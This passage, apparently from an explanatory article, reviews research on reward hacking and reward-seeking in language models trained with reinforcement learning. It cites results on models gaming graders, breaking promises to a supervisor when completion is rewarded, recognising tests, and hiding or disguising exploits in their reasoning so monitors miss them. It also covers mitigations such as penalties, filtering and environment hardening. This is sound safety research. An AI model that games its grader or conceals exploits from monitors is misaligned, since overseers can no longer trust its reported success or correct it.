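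This loop probably doesn't count as reward hacking. Laps earned a higher visible score (24.1) than the loop (9.4), so GPT-5-mini was stuck in a poor strategy rather than profiting from a flaw. The prompts also left out the purpose of the game. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, compared with 48.4 for the Thinking version. They conclude that the missing goal isn't the main cause of the failures, but stating it closed about half the gap between the two versions, which is a large share.

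Good scores can be misleading too. In a game that tests whether an agent resists interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a high hidden score because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on these games. The visible score rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. Assigning credit more finely, prompting the models to explore and encouraging more random behaviour did not solve the problem.

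Their explanation is that a competent model quickly finds a habit that earns some reward and settles on it before trying the safe route. The model has to try honest behaviour, like an exploit, before training can reinforce it. But if the visible score is higher for the wrong behaviour, better exploration only helps the model find that behaviour, and the designer has to change the score.

### Learning to please the grader

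Besides particular exploits, training might teach a model the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeking agent at the retailer would write an honest query if it believed the grader used a second, hidden database, and might print "Leeds" if it believed the grader didn't.

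On a well-graded task, a reward-seeker behaves just like an agent that wants to answer the question. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents which stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse.
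3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

Stating these preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one recorded case, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer.

The main task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. The researchers compared two checkpoints (saved versions of a model), one from early and one from late in a reinforcement-learning run of o3.

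| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. They do show that the model's behaviour came to depend much more on its beliefs about the grader.

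The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, where the documents covered style choices such as which quotation marks to use. Responses to documents about other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little across checkpoints. Those responses should also have grown stronger if later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents.

Learning to exploit tests seems to have a similar effect. The researchers compared the ordinary gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to hack rewards. The ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the reward-hacking version by 86.

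The trend may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. The amount of reinforcement learning or the quality of its graders might explain the difference, but two models are too few to tell.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

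Training on a wider range of tasks could stop the model from relying on the flaws in a few of them, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that it would remove reward-seeking. They reason that a reward-seeker adapts to each new grader and can score as well as a model that does what its developers intended, so training wouldn't favor one over the other.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework measures the training pressures behind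 these changes, giving researchers a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

Varied training environments could favour reward-seeking. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts in one environment. A trick that works only there has 10,000 chances to earn reward. If the attempts are split evenly across 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them has 100 chances, while working out what the grader checks still has 10,000.

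Fixing a task removes the reward for one trick, but the general strategy of looking for tricks can still earn reward on other tasks. Fixing tasks one by one may therefore leave the model inclined to use that strategy.

However, doing what the designer intended also works everywhere. Where the grader is sound, it should score about as well as reward-seeking, so task variety alone doesn't favour either strategy. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage only where the grader rewards something the designer didn't want. Each repair reduces that advantage, even if it can't undo a tendency the model already has.

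### Training models not to exploit

Developers can also try to change a model's tendency to cheat directly. Khalifa and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in the number game, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model most prone to cheating. In one of them, inoculation prompting, developers instruct the model to use the loophole during training, then remove the instruction. They hope the model will associate cheating with the instruction and stop when it is gone.

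| Method | Effect on honest success |
|---|---|
| Strict prompt that forbids changing the tests | Fell to zero |
| Milder version of that prompt | Settled near 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for cheating | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing cheating examples before reinforcement learning | Reached about 78% |

All these methods brought cheating below 20%, so they differed mainly in how well the model could still play the game. The strict prompt would have looked successful if judged by its low exploit rate alone, but the model had stopped solving problems.

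Depending on its size, the penalty reduced the reward for cheating from 1 to between 0.75 and 0.25, which is still more than the 0 for an honest failure. If one attempt cheats and three fail honestly, GRPO gives the cheating attempt an advantage of +1.73, the same as without a penalty. The penalty discourages cheating only when honest attempts succeed often enough to raise the group's average above the cheating score. That was possible in the number game, but it would be less likely on the programming problems used by Hu and colleagues.

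A developer could instead drop every detected exploit from the update. Training would then stop reinforcing those attempts but wouldn't discourage them, and any exploit the detector missed would still earn full credit.

Either approach needs a way to detect exploits. In the number game, every way of cheating involves changing something that the model should leave alone, so a program can detect it by comparing the files before and after. The query that prints "Leeds" leaves no such trace. A developer could check the model's reasoning, but it doesn't always show the exploit. Among models with visible reasoning, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploit episodes, so a monitor that relied on finding a rationale would miss the rest. In the experiment with synthetic documents, the reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the exploits by the two Qwen models and nearly all of those by Llama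 and Gemma, although nothing in the training was meant to encourage concealment.

Højmark and colleagues warn that if a model is a reward-seeker, training it against observed exploits may teach it only what graders reward in those situations and leave its underlying tendency unchanged.

### The case for relying on design anyway

Most people who set tasks for an agent can't retrain it, but they can change the environment, which helps with many models at once. Thaman's hardening measures prevented most exploits across models with very different training, and he calls environment design "a tractable first-line defense".

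The training methods also depend on task design, because a penalty needs a detector and filtering examples needs a reliable check of which solutions are correct. Someone who has such a check could often build it into the grader, unless it takes too many resources to run on every attempt. In that case, Khalifa and colleagues recommend using it once to clean the examples before reinforcement learning begins.

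Relying on the model's good behaviour is risky because it may not carry over to a new setting, as the contrasting results for Claude Opus 4.7 show. A designer can try to exploit a task before releasing it and fix any flaws they find, but nobody can test a model in every setting where people will use it.

Designers gain more from a good grader when the model seeks reward, because such a model follows its grader more closely. For example, the late o3 checkpoint seldom broke its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

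That benefit depends on the model expecting a grader. When the retailer's staff ask the agent new questions, there is no gold query, and the staff may never check most of the answers. An agent that has learned only to satisfy graders then has no particular reason to answer the question, though one that has learned to answer questions will probably still do so.
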